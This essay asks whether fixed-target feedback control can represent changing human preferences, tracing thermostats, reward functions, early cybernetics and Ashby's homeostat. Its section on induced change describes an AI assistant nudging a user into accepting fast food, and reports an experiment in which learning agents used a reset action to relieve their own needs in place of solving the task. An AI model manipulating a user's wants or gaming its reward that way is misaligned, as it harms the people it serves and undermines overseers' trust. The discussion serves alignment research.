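# Whether fixed-target feedback control can represent human preferences that change over time

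## Thermostats, preferences and two meanings of a fixed target

A thermostat measures a room's temperature and runs a heater to keep the room near a chosen value. Suppose someone has set the dial to 20 °C and the room is at 17 °C. The thermostat subtracts 17 from 20, gets 3, and switches the heater on because the result is above zero. As the room warms, the difference shrinks, and the heater stays on until the difference reaches zero at 20 °C. When the room cools below 20 °C, the heater comes on again.

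Engineers call the chosen value the set point, and the difference between the set point and the measured state the error. Negative feedback uses the error to drive action that reduces it. It is called negative because the correction opposes the error; positive feedback would turn the heater up as the room grew hotter. Many household thermostats leave a small band around the set point, for example switching on at 19.5 and off at 20.5, so that the heater does not turn on and off rapidly. Better ones supply heat in proportion to the error. In all of them, the loop corrects for an open window or a cold night without any information about the cause, and nothing in the loop changes the set point of 20, which a person sets on the dial.

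In the 1940s the founders of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, took devices like thermostats as the model of goal-directed behaviour and defined purpose in terms of negative feedback. A related idea appears in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual practice as modelling human preferences with one static scoring rule and training a system to maximise it. But people's wants change over an afternoon or over decades, sometimes because of the system that serves them. Whether a controller with a fixed target can represent such wants depends a good deal on what "fixed target" means.

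### Preferences, utilities and rewards

Economists and decision theorists use "preference" to mean a person's ranking of options at a given time. For example, this afternoon Ana prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water. Theorists usually add two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* sets out along with the disputes about them. The ranking is complete if it covers every pair of options, and transitive if preferring tea to coffee and coffee to water means also preferring tea to water. If a ranking of a finite list of options meets both conditions, theorists can assign each option a number so that the preferred option always gets the higher number. This assignment is called a utility function.

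The numbers 2 for tea, 1 for coffee and 0 for water represent Ana's ranking, and so do 90, 5 and 3. The gaps between the numbers start to matter when outcomes depend on chance. If Ana can choose between coffee for certain and a coin toss between tea and water, the first set of numbers makes both options worth 1, so she is indifferent. The second set makes the coin toss worth 46.5 and the coffee worth 5, so she should choose the coin toss.

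A reward function belongs to the machine. It is used in reinforcement learning, a method in which a program adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to score higher. The function assigns a number to each step, which consists of a state, the action taken there and the state that follows. Training searches for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. Alignment researchers try to make the reward match what a person prefers, usually by inferring it from choices or ratings.

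Carroll and colleagues informally define a person's reward function as the best available learning technique's estimate of how the person would currently evaluate each possible step. This inference is imperfect because it mixes preferences with beliefs, moods and biases. For example, a weak chess player's moves can produce a reward function that favors losing. So when the learned reward function differs between Monday and Friday, the person's preferences may have changed, or only her mood.

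### Holding a value and maximising a score

A thermostat set to 20 °C stops heating when the room reaches that temperature. By contrast, an AI whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible has no stopping point, because each additional clip raises its score. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) discusses this cautionary tale, which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as a failure to balance objectives. A regulator with a set point of 1,000 clips would stop at 1,000, and 1,200 would count as an error.

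Still, "hold this value" translates easily into "optimise this function". Suppose a room's score is minus the distance of its temperature from 20. The score is −3 at both 17 and 23, and reaches its maximum of 0 at 20, so a system that maximised it would bring the room to 20 and keep it there. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) translates homeostasis, the regulation by which a living body keeps its internal state stable, in the same way. The "drive" is the mismatch between the current state and the stable one, and the best policy minimises its expected size. A variant penalises mismatch in only one direction, as a household with a heater but no air conditioning might care about cold and put up with heat.

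One can also give the score step by step, as a reward for reducing the drive, defined here as the square of the error. Warming the room from 17 to 18 reduces the drive from 9 to 4, for a reward of 5. The next degree gives 3 and the last, to 20, gives 1, for a total of 9. Letting the room cool to 19 and then reheating it gains nothing, since the cooling gives a reward of -1 and the reheating gives 1. Metoyer (2026) shows in *Satisfied, Not Solving* that the intermediate terms cancel in general, so the total reward under any policy cannot exceed the initial drive. This reward comes from a neuroscientific model by Keramati and Gutkin, who proved that seeking such rewards is equivalent to seeking physiological stability.

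Regulation is therefore a special case of maximisation in which the function has a peak the system can reach. Some researchers have proposed bounded goals of this sort for AI systems because they reduce the incentive for extreme action, though they do not remove it entirely. If the weather is uncertain, a system that thoroughly maximised the thermostat's score could still improve its expected score by adding thicker walls or a spare furnace to cut the expected error from 0.1 degrees to 0.01. An ordinary thermostat stops at 20 degrees partly because its target is bounded and partly because it is a simple switch that does not search for better plans.

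### Constant set point or fixed criterion

In the narrow sense, a fixed target is a constant set point, such as 20 °C. In the broad sense, it is an unchanging rule for scoring outcomes or whole histories, and that rule may take a person's changing wants as an input. For example, if $x_t$ is the room's temperature at time $t$ and $s_t$ is the thermostat's dial setting, the narrow version penalises the distance between $x_t$ and 20, while the broad version penalises the distance between $x_t$ and $s_t$. Engineers call following a changing set point "tracking", and every household thermostat does this when someone adjusts the dial.

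Because people's preferences change, a constant set point cannot represent them, but this objection does not rule out a fixed criterion.

Carroll and colleagues prove that changing preferences can always be reduced to a fixed criterion, provided that someone has already chosen a rule for scoring complete histories. In their model, a person's reward function may differ from one step to the next, and the AI's actions may be the reason. The rule gives a single score to each complete history, including a record of what the person wanted at each moment. Any such rule can be turned into an ordinary problem with one static reward. The "state" at each moment contains everything that has happened so far, and the reward is zero at every step until the last, when it equals the rule's score for the whole history. A policy is best in the problem with changing preferences exactly when it is best in this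 static one.

Most of the difficulty comes from that proviso. Suppose Dana wants her house at 20 degrees in October but at 18 by February, and the house stays at 18 for all 28 days of February. The house is 2 degrees off every day by her October preference, which adds up to 56 degree-days over the month. The error is zero by her preference at the time, and 28 degree-days by a compromise target of 19. All three rules are fixed, and the temperature record gives no reason to choose one over another.

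A natural reply is to include Dana's wants among the facts that determine the reward, and to use a single fixed formula throughout. Carroll and colleagues consider this and find that it doesn't settle the matter. Dana may have one set of wants when a step begins and another when it ends. If the two sets disagree about that step, the formula has to follow one or combine them. The defender of fixed targets is therefore right that a fixed formula can represent changing preferences, but this is easy to show and leaves open which wants should have authority. The proof also assumes a rule that assigns a single number to a whole life or history, so it gives no reason to accept such a rule to anyone who doubts that one number is enough.

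### Four kinds of preference change

Everyday talk of changed preferences covers at least four different things, and they make different demands on a controller.

A person's preferences can change because she changes her mind about how to achieve an end she already had. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. In an illustration with invented numbers, she values a year without cavities at 10 and a year with them at 0. She thinks her chance of avoiding cavities is 90 per cent with fluoride and 70 per cent with plain toothpaste, and she counts fluoride's higher price as a cost of 1. Fluoride therefore scores 8 and plain toothpaste 7. After reading a magazine article, she wrongly comes to believe that fluoride does nothing. Fluoride's score falls to 6, so she switches brands, although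 she still wants the same thing from toothpaste. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's model of preference change, the values of fully described possible worlds likewise stay fixed and only their probabilities change.

In other cases the situation changes. A man wants breakfast at seven but not at half past eight, because he has eaten. Carroll and colleagues also use breakfast as an example, and think it debatable whether such a case counts as preference change. A fuller description of his ranking, that he prefers breakfast when hungry and no breakfast when full, was true all morning.

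A preference can also change because the end itself has changed. Shakespeare's Benedick, whom the encyclopedia quotes, observes that a man may love a meat in his youth and be unable to bear it in old age. The man need not have learned anything new about the meat. To tell this from a change of information, one can ask whether the old end and the new facts would together account for the new ranking. This can be hard to answer, as the philosopher Richard Brandt's example of a rich man who grew up poor and still has an aversion to luxuries shows. If the aversion rests on a belief that spending will ruin him, correcting the belief should remove it, but if it has become part of his character, he can agree that he is rich and still dislike luxuries. *Preference Change*, by Cadilhac, Asher and colleagues, objects to models in which every option is known in advance and preferences change only when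 beliefs do. It argues that a preference can also change when an unforeseen possibility comes to light, or with no measurable change of belief.

Finally, a person can change the standard by which she judges her own ends. Philosophers call such standards second-order preferences, or meta-preferences, meaning preferences about which preferences to have or how they may be changed. For example, a smoker who never minded her habit may come to wish that she did not want cigarettes. She still prefers having a cigarette after dinner to not having one, just as she did last year, but she now sees satisfying that preference as a lapse rather than a success.

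When a person gets new information, a controller needs to act differently towards the same set point. When the situation changes, it needs a rule with more inputs, and when the person's ends change, it needs a new set point. After a change of standard, the controller may have to discount the set point implied by the person's own behaviour, whereas an ordinary thermostat accepts the setting it is given. Changes in valuation are also harder to check than changes in belief. According to the encyclopedia, beliefs can be judged by whether they are true and have certainty as an upper limit, while valuations have no such criterion. A dentist can correct the shopper about fluoride, but no measurement could show that Benedick's ageing man was wrong to stop liking meat.

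The boundaries between these kinds depend partly on how we describe the case. We could say that the ageing man has had a lifelong preference for meat when young and none when old, which treats the change in his ends as a change in his situation. Redescribing a moving set point as a fixed criterion works the same way and has the same drawback, since we can identify the lifelong preference only after the change has happened.

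### Independent and induced change

Any of these changes can be independent, meaning that the controller's actions do not cause it, or induced, meaning that they do, whether or not anyone intended it. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If a new job left her too tired to care and she started asking for burgers, the change would be independent. In their version, the developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and training has favoured soothing her worries about health over encouraging her to eat well. The change is induced, because the assistant's behaviour leads her to become content with fast food.

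To make the distinction exact, they compare how a person's reward function would evolve if the system always did nothing with how it evolves under the policy in use, and they define any difference as influence. This definition requires a clear sense of "doing nothing", which they acknowledge can be hard to specify in practice. If someone already consults an assistant every day, for example, having it stop responding is also an intervention.

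Induced change matters so much because a system can eliminate an error by changing either the measured state or the target. With the room at 17 degrees and the dial at 20, heating the room by three degrees brings the error to zero, and so does turning the dial down to 17. A wall thermostat cannot turn its own dial, but a system that talks with a person all day, or chooses what she reads, may well be able to change what she wants.

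Tampering with the measurement also shrinks the error, as holding a match under a thermostat's sensor does, and a bounded target proved weak protection against this in one set of experiments. Metoyer gave learning agents in a small simulated world a capped reward for relieving artificial needs, along with an action that reset those needs. The agents learned a key-and-door task in 2 of 80 training runs with the reset action, against 71 of 80 without it. A calculation made after the experiments indicated that the best strategy under the reward still involved solving the task, so the failure came from the learning rather than from what the reward favoured. The cap on the reward did not prevent this failure, though the result covers only one learning algorithm in simple grid worlds.

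Devices and theories as far apart as a furnace control and an economic model of taste become comparable if one asks the same four questions of each:

1. What is the target?
2. Who sets it?
3. What can change it?
4. Once it has changed, what counts as error?

A thermostat's target is an air temperature at the sensor, which the occupant sets and changes by turning the dial. If the dial goes from 20 to 18 while the room is at 20, the error jumps from 0 to −2, and the heater stays off until the room has cooled. The same thing happens whether the occupant turned the dial after some thought or a toddler turned it in passing, because the device measures every error relative to the set point and has no reference for measuring an error in the set point itself.

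## The 1943 definition of purpose as negative feedback

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow, turned negative feedback into a general account of purpose. It proposed a way of classifying behaviour that would apply equally to machines, animals and people. Its main example is a torpedo that seeks its target. It does not mention thermostats, although engineers had long used feedback in them and in steam-engine governors. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the new field began by generalising the idea of feedback as far as it would go.

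### How the paper classifies behaviour

Rosenblueth and colleagues study an object through the changes it produces in its surroundings and the outside events that change it, leaving aside its internal structure. They define "behaviour" as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. Since this definition covers almost everything, they narrow it in steps.

Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it. A thrown ball's behaviour is passive, and so is a bird's soaring, because the bird only controls energy that stays outside it. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or in space, with some other object or event. By this test, many machines have no purpose of their own. A clock is useful to its owner, but its hands do not move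 towards a final position, and a gun works just as well when fired at random. The torpedo is purposeful because reaching the target is part of how it works.

Purposeful behaviour involves feedback if signals from the goal modify the behaviour while it is happening. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for anything it sees during the strike to change its movement, so the strike has a goal but no feedback. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also claims that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require negative feedback. This seems to exclude the snake's strike, but the paper requires only that signals from the goal arrive at some time, and the snake may see the frog before it strikes.

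"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" revives the word "teleological", an old philosophical term for what happens for the sake of an end, to describe behaviour under continuing correction. Many scientists distrusted the word because it seemed to make a future event the cause of a present one. On the new definition, the torpedo turns because of the signals reaching it now, which depend on the difference between its present state and the final one.

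Finally, feedback may or may not be predictive. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes what the paper calls second-order prediction, because the thrower must foresee the paths of both the stone and the target.

These last distinctions matter because, according to the paper, continuous feedback is especially effective when the goal is "not stationary". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a pursuer measures the gap to its target every second and moves by half of it, while the target moves away at 1 metre a second. The gap settles at 2 metres, where the pursuer and the target both move 1 metre each second. If the pursuer also adds the metre the target is about to move, the gap halves every second and soon almost vanishes.

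Larger corrections can also reduce the lag, but if they are too large they can make the error grow. If a pursuer moves by two and a half times the gap, an error of 1 metre becomes an overshoot of 1.5 metres, then one of 2.25 metres the other way, even if the target stands still. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that fails in this way while chasing a moving light. They compare it to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

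So the original model already allowed for moving targets, and the fact that people's wants move too is no objection to it. But when the ship changes course, the torpedo's goal of hitting it stays fixed. The torpedo's builders chose that goal, and the paper describes no process that would replace it. If the torpedo switched to a second ship, its error would become the distance to that ship, and nothing in its steering mechanism would correct the switch.

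To apply the model to changing preferences, the person's current wants must replace the ship as the target. The controller then needs signals that reveal those wants, and someone must already have decided that it should follow them.

### The anti-aircraft predictor

The idea grew out of a wartime problem in which the target moved partly because of what the controller did. Najafi and Galison (2003) recount in *The Ontology of the Enemy* that Wiener offered his services to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, in September 1940, at the height of the German air raids on Britain. Aircraft had become so fast relative to shells that gunners had to aim at where a plane would be when the shell arrived. Wiener (1948) explains in *Cybernetics* that the simplest method was to extend the plane's course in a straight line, but that a pilot would probably start to zigzag after the first shell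 burst.

A pilot who could dodge freely and unpredictably would be nearly impossible to hit. But too sharp a turn would knock him out or break up the plane, the controls took time to act, and a man under fire was likely to fall back on his training. Wiener hoped these limits made flight paths regular enough for a machine to extrapolate. To produce trial data, Bigelow built an apparatus in which a spot of light moved across a wall and an operator tried to follow it with a second spot. The control gave the operator's hand misleading sensations and set the second spot's speed instead of its position, so the operator could not follow accurately. The machine predicted these laboratory tracks fairly well.

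Real flights were harder to predict. In *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, Wiener (1942) reported on a version that used the last 10 seconds of a plane's course to predict its position 20 seconds ahead. It was not substantially better than a simpler method or existing practice. He also stated that any statistical prediction requires the statistics of the course to stay much the same from one stretch to another, so the target could move as long as the way it moved was stable.

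A successful controller might have upset that stability. The government's fire-control division pointed out in a covering note that if fire became deadly enough against planes flying straight, enemy pilots would be forced to stop flying straight. The controller would then have caused the change in its target's path, but the pilot would still want to carry out his mission and survive.

A second difficulty in the report is how it measures error. The gunners wanted hits, but counts of hits are awkward to handle mathematically, so Wiener minimised the average squared distance between the predicted and actual positions. He knew this measure had serious faults. For illustration, he assumed that a burst within 40 yards destroys a plane. Suppose one method misses by 10, 10, 10 and 200 yards, and another misses by 50 yards four times. The first destroys three planes and the second none, but Wiener's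 criterion favours the second because its average squared error is 2,500, compared with 10,075 for the first.

The project's lasting result was a hypothesis about people. Both the gunner and the pilot were parts of the system under study, and Wiener and Bigelow came to think that feedback was central to voluntary action. When someone picks up a pencil, her nervous system senses how far the pencil is from being picked up, and her movement reduces that amount without her choosing which muscles to contract. If this was right, faulty feedback ought to make a hand overshoot and oscillate. They asked Rosenblueth whether any such disorder existed, and he answered at once that it did and was called "purpose tremor". Wiener regarded this as a most significant confirmation. The tremor is good evidence that feedback guides a movement towards a goal the person already has, but it doesn't show how she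 came to have that goal.

### Taylor's objections and the pursuing car

Richard Taylor, a philosopher at Brown University, thought the definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, Taylor (1950) noted that even a static object "behaves" if other things move around it, as a lamp post does when a bus passes. He also noted that the 1943 paper never defines "correlation", although its definition of a goal depends on the term. In ordinary usage, two things are correlated if they have some mutual relationship, which is an easy condition to meet. A wind-up toy car that runs into a skirting board and stops has reached a definite spatial relationship with the board, so an observer could call the board its goal.

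Feedback helps with this case because the torpedo turns after a ship that moves, whereas the toy carries on as before if someone moves the skirting board. But Taylor's deeper worry was that one cannot identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. Suppose a torpedo steers by sound and follows a noise-making decoy away from the ship. Its behaviour fits the goal "reach the loudest noise" perfectly. To say that it missed its goal, we have to mention what the navy wanted, which is not a fact about the torpedo's inputs and outputs.

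He also objected that people pursue goals that do not exist. A man can search a drawer for matches when there are none in the house. His search is plainly purposeful, but he receives no signals from the matches, and there is no object with which he could become correlated. One can save the feedback account by placing the goal inside the searcher, much as a thermostat can hold a setting of 20 °C in a cold room where nothing is at that temperature. This seems a good repair, but it gives up part of the original method, which excluded internal structure.

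In *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied with some irritation that Taylor seemed to object to nearly everything in their paper. Their best-known argument concerns a car following a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether a human driver or suitable sensors and controls steered it. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback devices, opens by quoting this argument.

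This is a fair challenge to anyone who infers a driver's purpose from his car's movements but refuses to do the same for a machine. However, the words "clear purpose of running him down" already state the purpose that the observer is supposed to discover. The driver might only want to frighten the man or return his wallet, and the car could take exactly the same path until the last few metres.

Taylor granted in a rejoinder that the reply had removed some of the difficulties, but thought that fundamental questions remained. He remarked that an agent does not need to infer his own purpose from watching his behaviour. He also offered his own account in terms of belief and desire, using both words so broadly that a man whose chair collapses under him counts as having believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor also observed that in 1917 the philosopher R.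 B. Perry had reviewed a thesis virtually identical to the feedback theory, with the thermostat and the steam-engine governor among his examples.

The car example can also test what each side's argument implies about changes of purpose, which neither side was discussing. Suppose the driver sets out to run the man down, but relents halfway and decides to stop just behind him and shout a warning. An observer who sees the car follow the man and stop could say that the goal changed, or that it was always to stop one metre behind him. The 1943 definition permits either interpretation. On Taylor's account, it is a further fact that the driver's desire changed at a certain point on the road.

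I assume few people would deny this further fact in their own case, so Taylor's objection does show that outward behaviour may not reveal when a person's ends changed, or that they changed at all.

The same difficulty arises with goals that stay constant, though, and it disappears if the driver tells the controller what he now wants. It is an objection to inferring a person's goals from outward movements alone. A controller with a better way of learning those goals might still be able to follow them.

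### Serving an end and having one

The philosopher Hans Jonas made a different objection in 1953. He argued that feedback explains how a thing serves a purpose, but not what it is to have one. The torpedo serves the navy's purpose of sinking the ship, and one can describe its steering completely without supposing that the torpedo wants anything.

The 1943 paper gives this objection some support. Rosenblueth and colleagues write that in a voluntary act we select a purpose, such as bringing a glass of water to the mouth, and the movements then follow automatically. The feedback they describe begins after the selection. The patient whose hand shakes still wants the water but has trouble carrying out the purpose. If one replied that thirst, itself a feedback process, led to the choice of the glass, Jonas could ask why thirst counts as wanting water when a falling water level in a tank does not.

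If feedback does not explain having an end, it presumably does not explain exchanging one end for another either. This is a gap in feedback as a theory of human purposes, but a much weaker objection to using a feedback device to serve those purposes, because a thermostat can follow its dial from 20 to 18 degrees without wanting warmth. The distinction matters more when the setting itself is in doubt, for example after a toddler has turned the dial. Only the householder has ends by which to judge the new setting, so a person has to decide which changes the device should follow.

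### Wiener's warning of 1960

By the end of the 1950s, machines that learned to play checkers could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued that such machines could act too fast for people to understand them in time. A machine trained on war games might win on points at the cost of national survival if the rules for victory did not match what the country wanted. The mismatch is like the one between average squared error and hits, but the stakes are far higher.

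Wiener's warning applies to machines that we cannot efficiently interfere with once we have started them. He wrote that we had better be quite sure that the purpose we put into such a machine is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it". Later readers could easily take this to mean that people have one settled purpose and that the task is to state it correctly.

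The condition about interference narrows Wiener's warning. He describes human action as feedback action too, so to prevent a disaster, people need information about what the machine is doing while they can still stop it. His example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner may go bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The owner's goal need not have changed. He presumably wanted a profitable business throughout, and maximum output was a poor stand-in for it.

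Suppose the bottles sell well, but after three months the owner loses interest in them and wants to make jars. The purpose in the machine passed Wiener's test because it was exactly what the owner really desired on the first day, yet the factory keeps making bottles. Wiener does not discuss a case like this. He does say that a scientist needs to continually re-evaluate his belief that science serves the human ends he cares about, but those ends may stay the same. He also says the brain can modify itself into a new machine, though he is writing about its superiority in the higher areas of logic.

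The warning therefore holds whether or not purposes change, but a check made only at the start cannot protect people who later want something different. The owner who comes to prefer jars would need a way to interfere with the factory even if his original instructions had been perfect.

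## Ashby's homeostat, a regulator that changes its own behaviour

If someone crosses two wires in a torpedo that steers by feedback, the rudder turns the wrong way and every correction makes the error larger. Animals have a similar problem, because they are born without many of the connections they will need. A kitten that meets an open fire for the first time may sniff at it, stalk it or walk into it, while an experienced cat moves closer when the fire burns low and backs away when it flares up. W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, wanted to know what sort of mechanism could change from behaving like the kitten to behaving like the cat without anyone rewiring it.

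In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) asked what sort of thermostat could be assembled at random and then rearrange its own parts until it kept the temperature steady. If an ordinary thermostat is set to 37 °C and the temperature is pushed up to 40 °C, the temperature might then stay between 36 and 40 °C. If one component is reversed, the temperature keeps climbing until it reaches a physical limit, such as the melting point of the solder.

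Ashby's answer was a machine he named the homeostat. University of Illinois Archives' *W. Ross Ashby* traces it to a 1946 journal entry and dates its successful test to March 1948. Later that year, in *Volume 11 of W. Ross Ashby's Journal*, Ashby (1948) dismissed negative feedback as "just too simple to be worth anything". That seems unfair, since negative feedback can guide a torpedo, but it describes a device that already works, and Ashby was trying to explain how a device could come to work.

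### Four needles and 390,625 combinations

The homeostat has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top that swings from side to side like a needle. A wire on the magnet dips into a trough of water with an electrode at each end, so the voltage it picks up depends on how far the needle has swung. The unit converts this voltage into a current proportional to the needle's distance from the centre and sends it to the other three units, where it passes through coils that push their needles. A unit can also feed its current back to itself. When one needle moves, the others move too, and their movement affects the first.

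Each connection has a direction, which determines whether a current pushes the needle left or right, and a strength. With some settings, all four needles settle at the centre and resist being moved. With others, they swing outwards faster and faster.

The operator can choose these settings by hand or leave them to a stepping switch. Each unit has one switch with 25 positions, and each position supplies different values for the connections. The four switches provide 390,625 combinations, though Ashby notes that not all of them differ. He took the values from a published table of random numbers, so nothing in the design favoured a combination that worked. Only the values are random, since the switch steps from one position to another.

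A relay in each unit closes when the needle swings about 45 degrees from the centre. While the relay is closed, the unit's switch steps to another setting at regular intervals. When a setting brings the needle back, the relay opens and the switch stays where it is.

### The reversed connection

Ashby's simplest demonstration used a single unit that fed its current back to itself through the switch. When he pushed the needle aside, it returned to the centre. He then reversed the connection between the unit's output and its input.

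Suppose the unit at first removes half of any deviation every second, so a push of 8 degrees shrinks to 4 and then 2. After the reversal, it adds half instead, and 8 degrees grows to 12, 18, 27 and so on. In Ashby's experiment, the needle moved away from the centre like this until it passed the limit and the switch moved. The first new setting happened to work with the reversed connection, so the needle returned to the centre, and when he pushed it again it came back as before.

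Ashby then reversed the connection a second time. The needle ran away again, and the switch stepped through three settings that failed before reaching one that worked. Because two reversals cancel out, the setting in use at the start would also have worked. The homeostat did not return to it because it has no record of which settings have worked.

In another run, Ashby joined two units. He controlled the strength of unit 1's effect on unit 2, $b$, by hand, and the switch controlled only the strength of unit 2's effect on unit 1, $a$. He then reversed $b$. If each needle also drifts back to the centre by itself at a rate of 1, the pair is stable when $ab$ is less than 1. Suppose $a$ is 2 and $b$ is −2, so $ab$ is −4. Reversing $b$ raises $ab$ to 4, and both needles run away. The switch can't restore $b$, but it can change $a$ to −2, which brings $ab$ back to −4. Roughly this happened in Ashby's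 run. An upward movement of needle 2 pushed needle 1 up before the reversal, and pushed it down after the switch had changed $a$. Ashby compared this to a rat that has learned to find food down the right fork of a maze and then has to learn to go left.

If a mechanic connects a plane's ailerons backwards, an autopilot that uses ordinary feedback will respond to a small roll by increasing it until the plane crashes. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first, but once the roll passed the limit, it would start trying other settings.

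The settings the homeostat finds can depend on peculiarities of the situation. Ashby once took a stable arrangement of three units and tied two of the needles together with a light glass fibre. This made the machine unstable, and the switches moved to new settings that worked with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the machine became unstable again.

### Essential variables and the two loops

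Ashby based his account of adaptation on essential variables, his term for quantities that are closely tied to an animal's survival and so linked to each other that a large change in one sooner or later causes large changes in the others. Cutting a man's hair from 4 inches to 1 doesn't affect his survival, whereas a drop in his systolic blood pressure from 120 to 30 would soon kill him. Ashby defined behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within their physiological limits.

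A step-function is a quantity that stays constant for a while, then jumps to a new value and stays there, as a fuse's resistance does when the fuse blows. The homeostat's connection settings are step-functions. An ultrastable system contains many step-functions, which jump when the system's behaviour brings it to certain critical states, such as a needle at 45 degrees. The system therefore discards ways of behaving that lead to those states and keeps one that does not.

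Di Paolo (2006), in *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, describes this as double feedback. Battle, in *A Mobile Homeostat with Three Degrees of Freedom*, gives a simplified equation for the homeostat that makes the two loops easy to see:

$$\dot{x}_i = \sum_k a_{ik}\,x_k$$

Here $x_i$ is the position of needle $i$, $\dot{x}_i$ is the rate at which it moves, and $a_{ik}$ is the strength and direction of needle $k$'s effect on needle $i$. The fast loop changes the positions $x$ while the connections $a$ stay the same. The slow loop changes the connections, but only when a needle has gone past its limit. In an animal, the fast loop runs between the body and its surroundings, as when a cat moves away when a fire gets hotter. The slow loop changes how the cat responds to fires.

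The slow loop saves a designer a great deal of work. Ashby estimated that an ordinary system with a thousand variables needs at least a thousand correct adjustments to be stable, while an ultrastable one needs only about six specifications. But the search for stability can be slow. If 20 connections each have an even chance of being right, and all 20 must be right at once, a random search would need about a million trials on average, or 36 days at three seconds each. Ashby recognised that ultrastability alone was inadequate for large systems, and spent later chapters on systems whose parts could adapt more independently.

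### A template for learning

The homeostat can fairly be called an "adaptive thermostat", since it corrects disturbances and can also repair the way it corrects them. But Ashby was more interested in learning. He described an experiment by the psychologist O. H. Mowrer, who put a rat in a box with an electrified floor and a pedal that stopped the shocks. The rat jumped, squealed and bit the floor until it happened to press the pedal. After ten trials, it usually went straight there. Ashby argued that the shocks pushed activity in the rat's brain past critical values, which kept changing the connections between sensation and movement until a shock led the rat to press the pedal.

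This explanation assumes that the brain contains step-functions that behave like the homeostat's switches. It also treats learning as very simple trial and error, in which each trial differs from the last but is no better informed, and the trials stop at the first success. Ashby's example of Stentor, a single-celled pond animal, does not fit this perfectly. When an experimenter drops coloured grains on it, Stentor usually bends away, then reverses the current of water around its mouth, then contracts into its tube, and finally leaves the tube altogether. This order looks more like an inherited list than a random search, because the responses that take less effort usually come first.

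The basic scheme can work without magnets and water. Archives Hub describes a letter in which Ashby told Alan Turing that he thought the ACE, the computer Turing had designed, could imitate the homeostat. Di Paolo later used a similar principle in robots that had evolved to approach a light while keeping the activity of their artificial neurons within bounds. When he swapped the left and right sensors, the activity went out of bounds and the connections began to change. Eventually the robots approached the light again.

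### The limits that the homeostat cannot revise

The homeostat can keep its needles near the centre in a vast number of ways, but it cannot change the 45-degree limit. If someone adjusted the relays to close at 20 degrees, the machine would reject settings that let a needle swing to 30, just as a thermostat follows a wrongly set dial. Searching for new settings doesn't give it new aims. Complexity Digest's *Principles of the self-organizing system* (2022) explains that Ashby attributed the homeostat's novel behaviour purely to the random reorganisation of its connections, not to any innate tendency to change by itself.

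Ashby held that an animal's species determines both its essential variables and their limits. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Homeostat* similarly interprets the essential values as a goal or ideal and counts changes in the machine's structure as adaptive relative to them. A change in the limits themselves is therefore neither adaptive nor maladaptive on this definition, because adaptation is judged against those limits.

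Battle had to choose such limits when he built a small wheeled robot on the homeostat's plan. The robot changed its connections at random whenever the light reaching it fell below a minimum that he had set. He fixed the connections that carried this signal so that the search could not alter them and let the robot ignore it. In many of the stable solutions it found, the robot spun on the spot. Battle called these degenerate and was more interested in a solution in which the robot drove backwards around the lamp every 6.7 seconds. Both kinds of solution satisfied the limits, which did not include his preference for orbiting.

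The idea of a limit is somewhat unclear here. Di Paolo asks how an essential variable can go out of bounds without causing death, and in what sense it is essential if it can. Ashby's account partly answers this by requiring the critical values that trigger a search to lie inside the fatal ones. A rat can then feel a shock and try something else before it is seriously harmed. This explains how a search can start in time, but it gives the animal two sets of limits that the search does not revise.

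A household controller built like the homeostat could therefore recover after an electrician swapped the wires for heating and cooling. But if the householder's preference changes from 20 degrees to 18, she still has to change the target herself.

### Whether wants are means to fixed bodily needs

A defender of fixed targets can reply that we have misidentified the target. Perhaps the householder's preferred temperature is only a setting, like the position of a switch, and the real target is her body temperature, which has hardly changed since she was born. On this view, people's changing wants are changing means to fixed bodily needs, and the homeostat represents those wants rather well.

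Ashby gives this reply a lot of support. He thought his account applied to much, if not all, normal adult behaviour, and he went through a motor car part by part to show how it helps keep the driver's essential variables within limits. The roof keeps his skin dry, the springs reduce the stress on his bones, and the brakes prevent a much greater stress. Someone who never wanted a car until he moved to the country may have found a new way to avoid getting cold and tired. Ashby also pointed out that if an observer cannot see a machine's step-functions, its changes of behaviour will seem spontaneous. Similarly, if we cannot see the bodily need that both a person's old want and his new one serve, we might believe that his ends have changed.

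The reply is less convincing for a want such as learning an instrument. Suppose Tom takes up the cello at 45. His blood sugar and temperature were normal before his first lesson, and so far the only physical effects of the lessons have been sore fingers and a stiff shoulder. The defender might say that Tom was lonely, that loneliness had raised his blood pressure, and that playing with a group each week brought it down. The defender could also explain why Tom plays the cello when joining a choir would presumably have worked as well. The homeostat keeps the first setting that works, and Tom may have come across the cello first.

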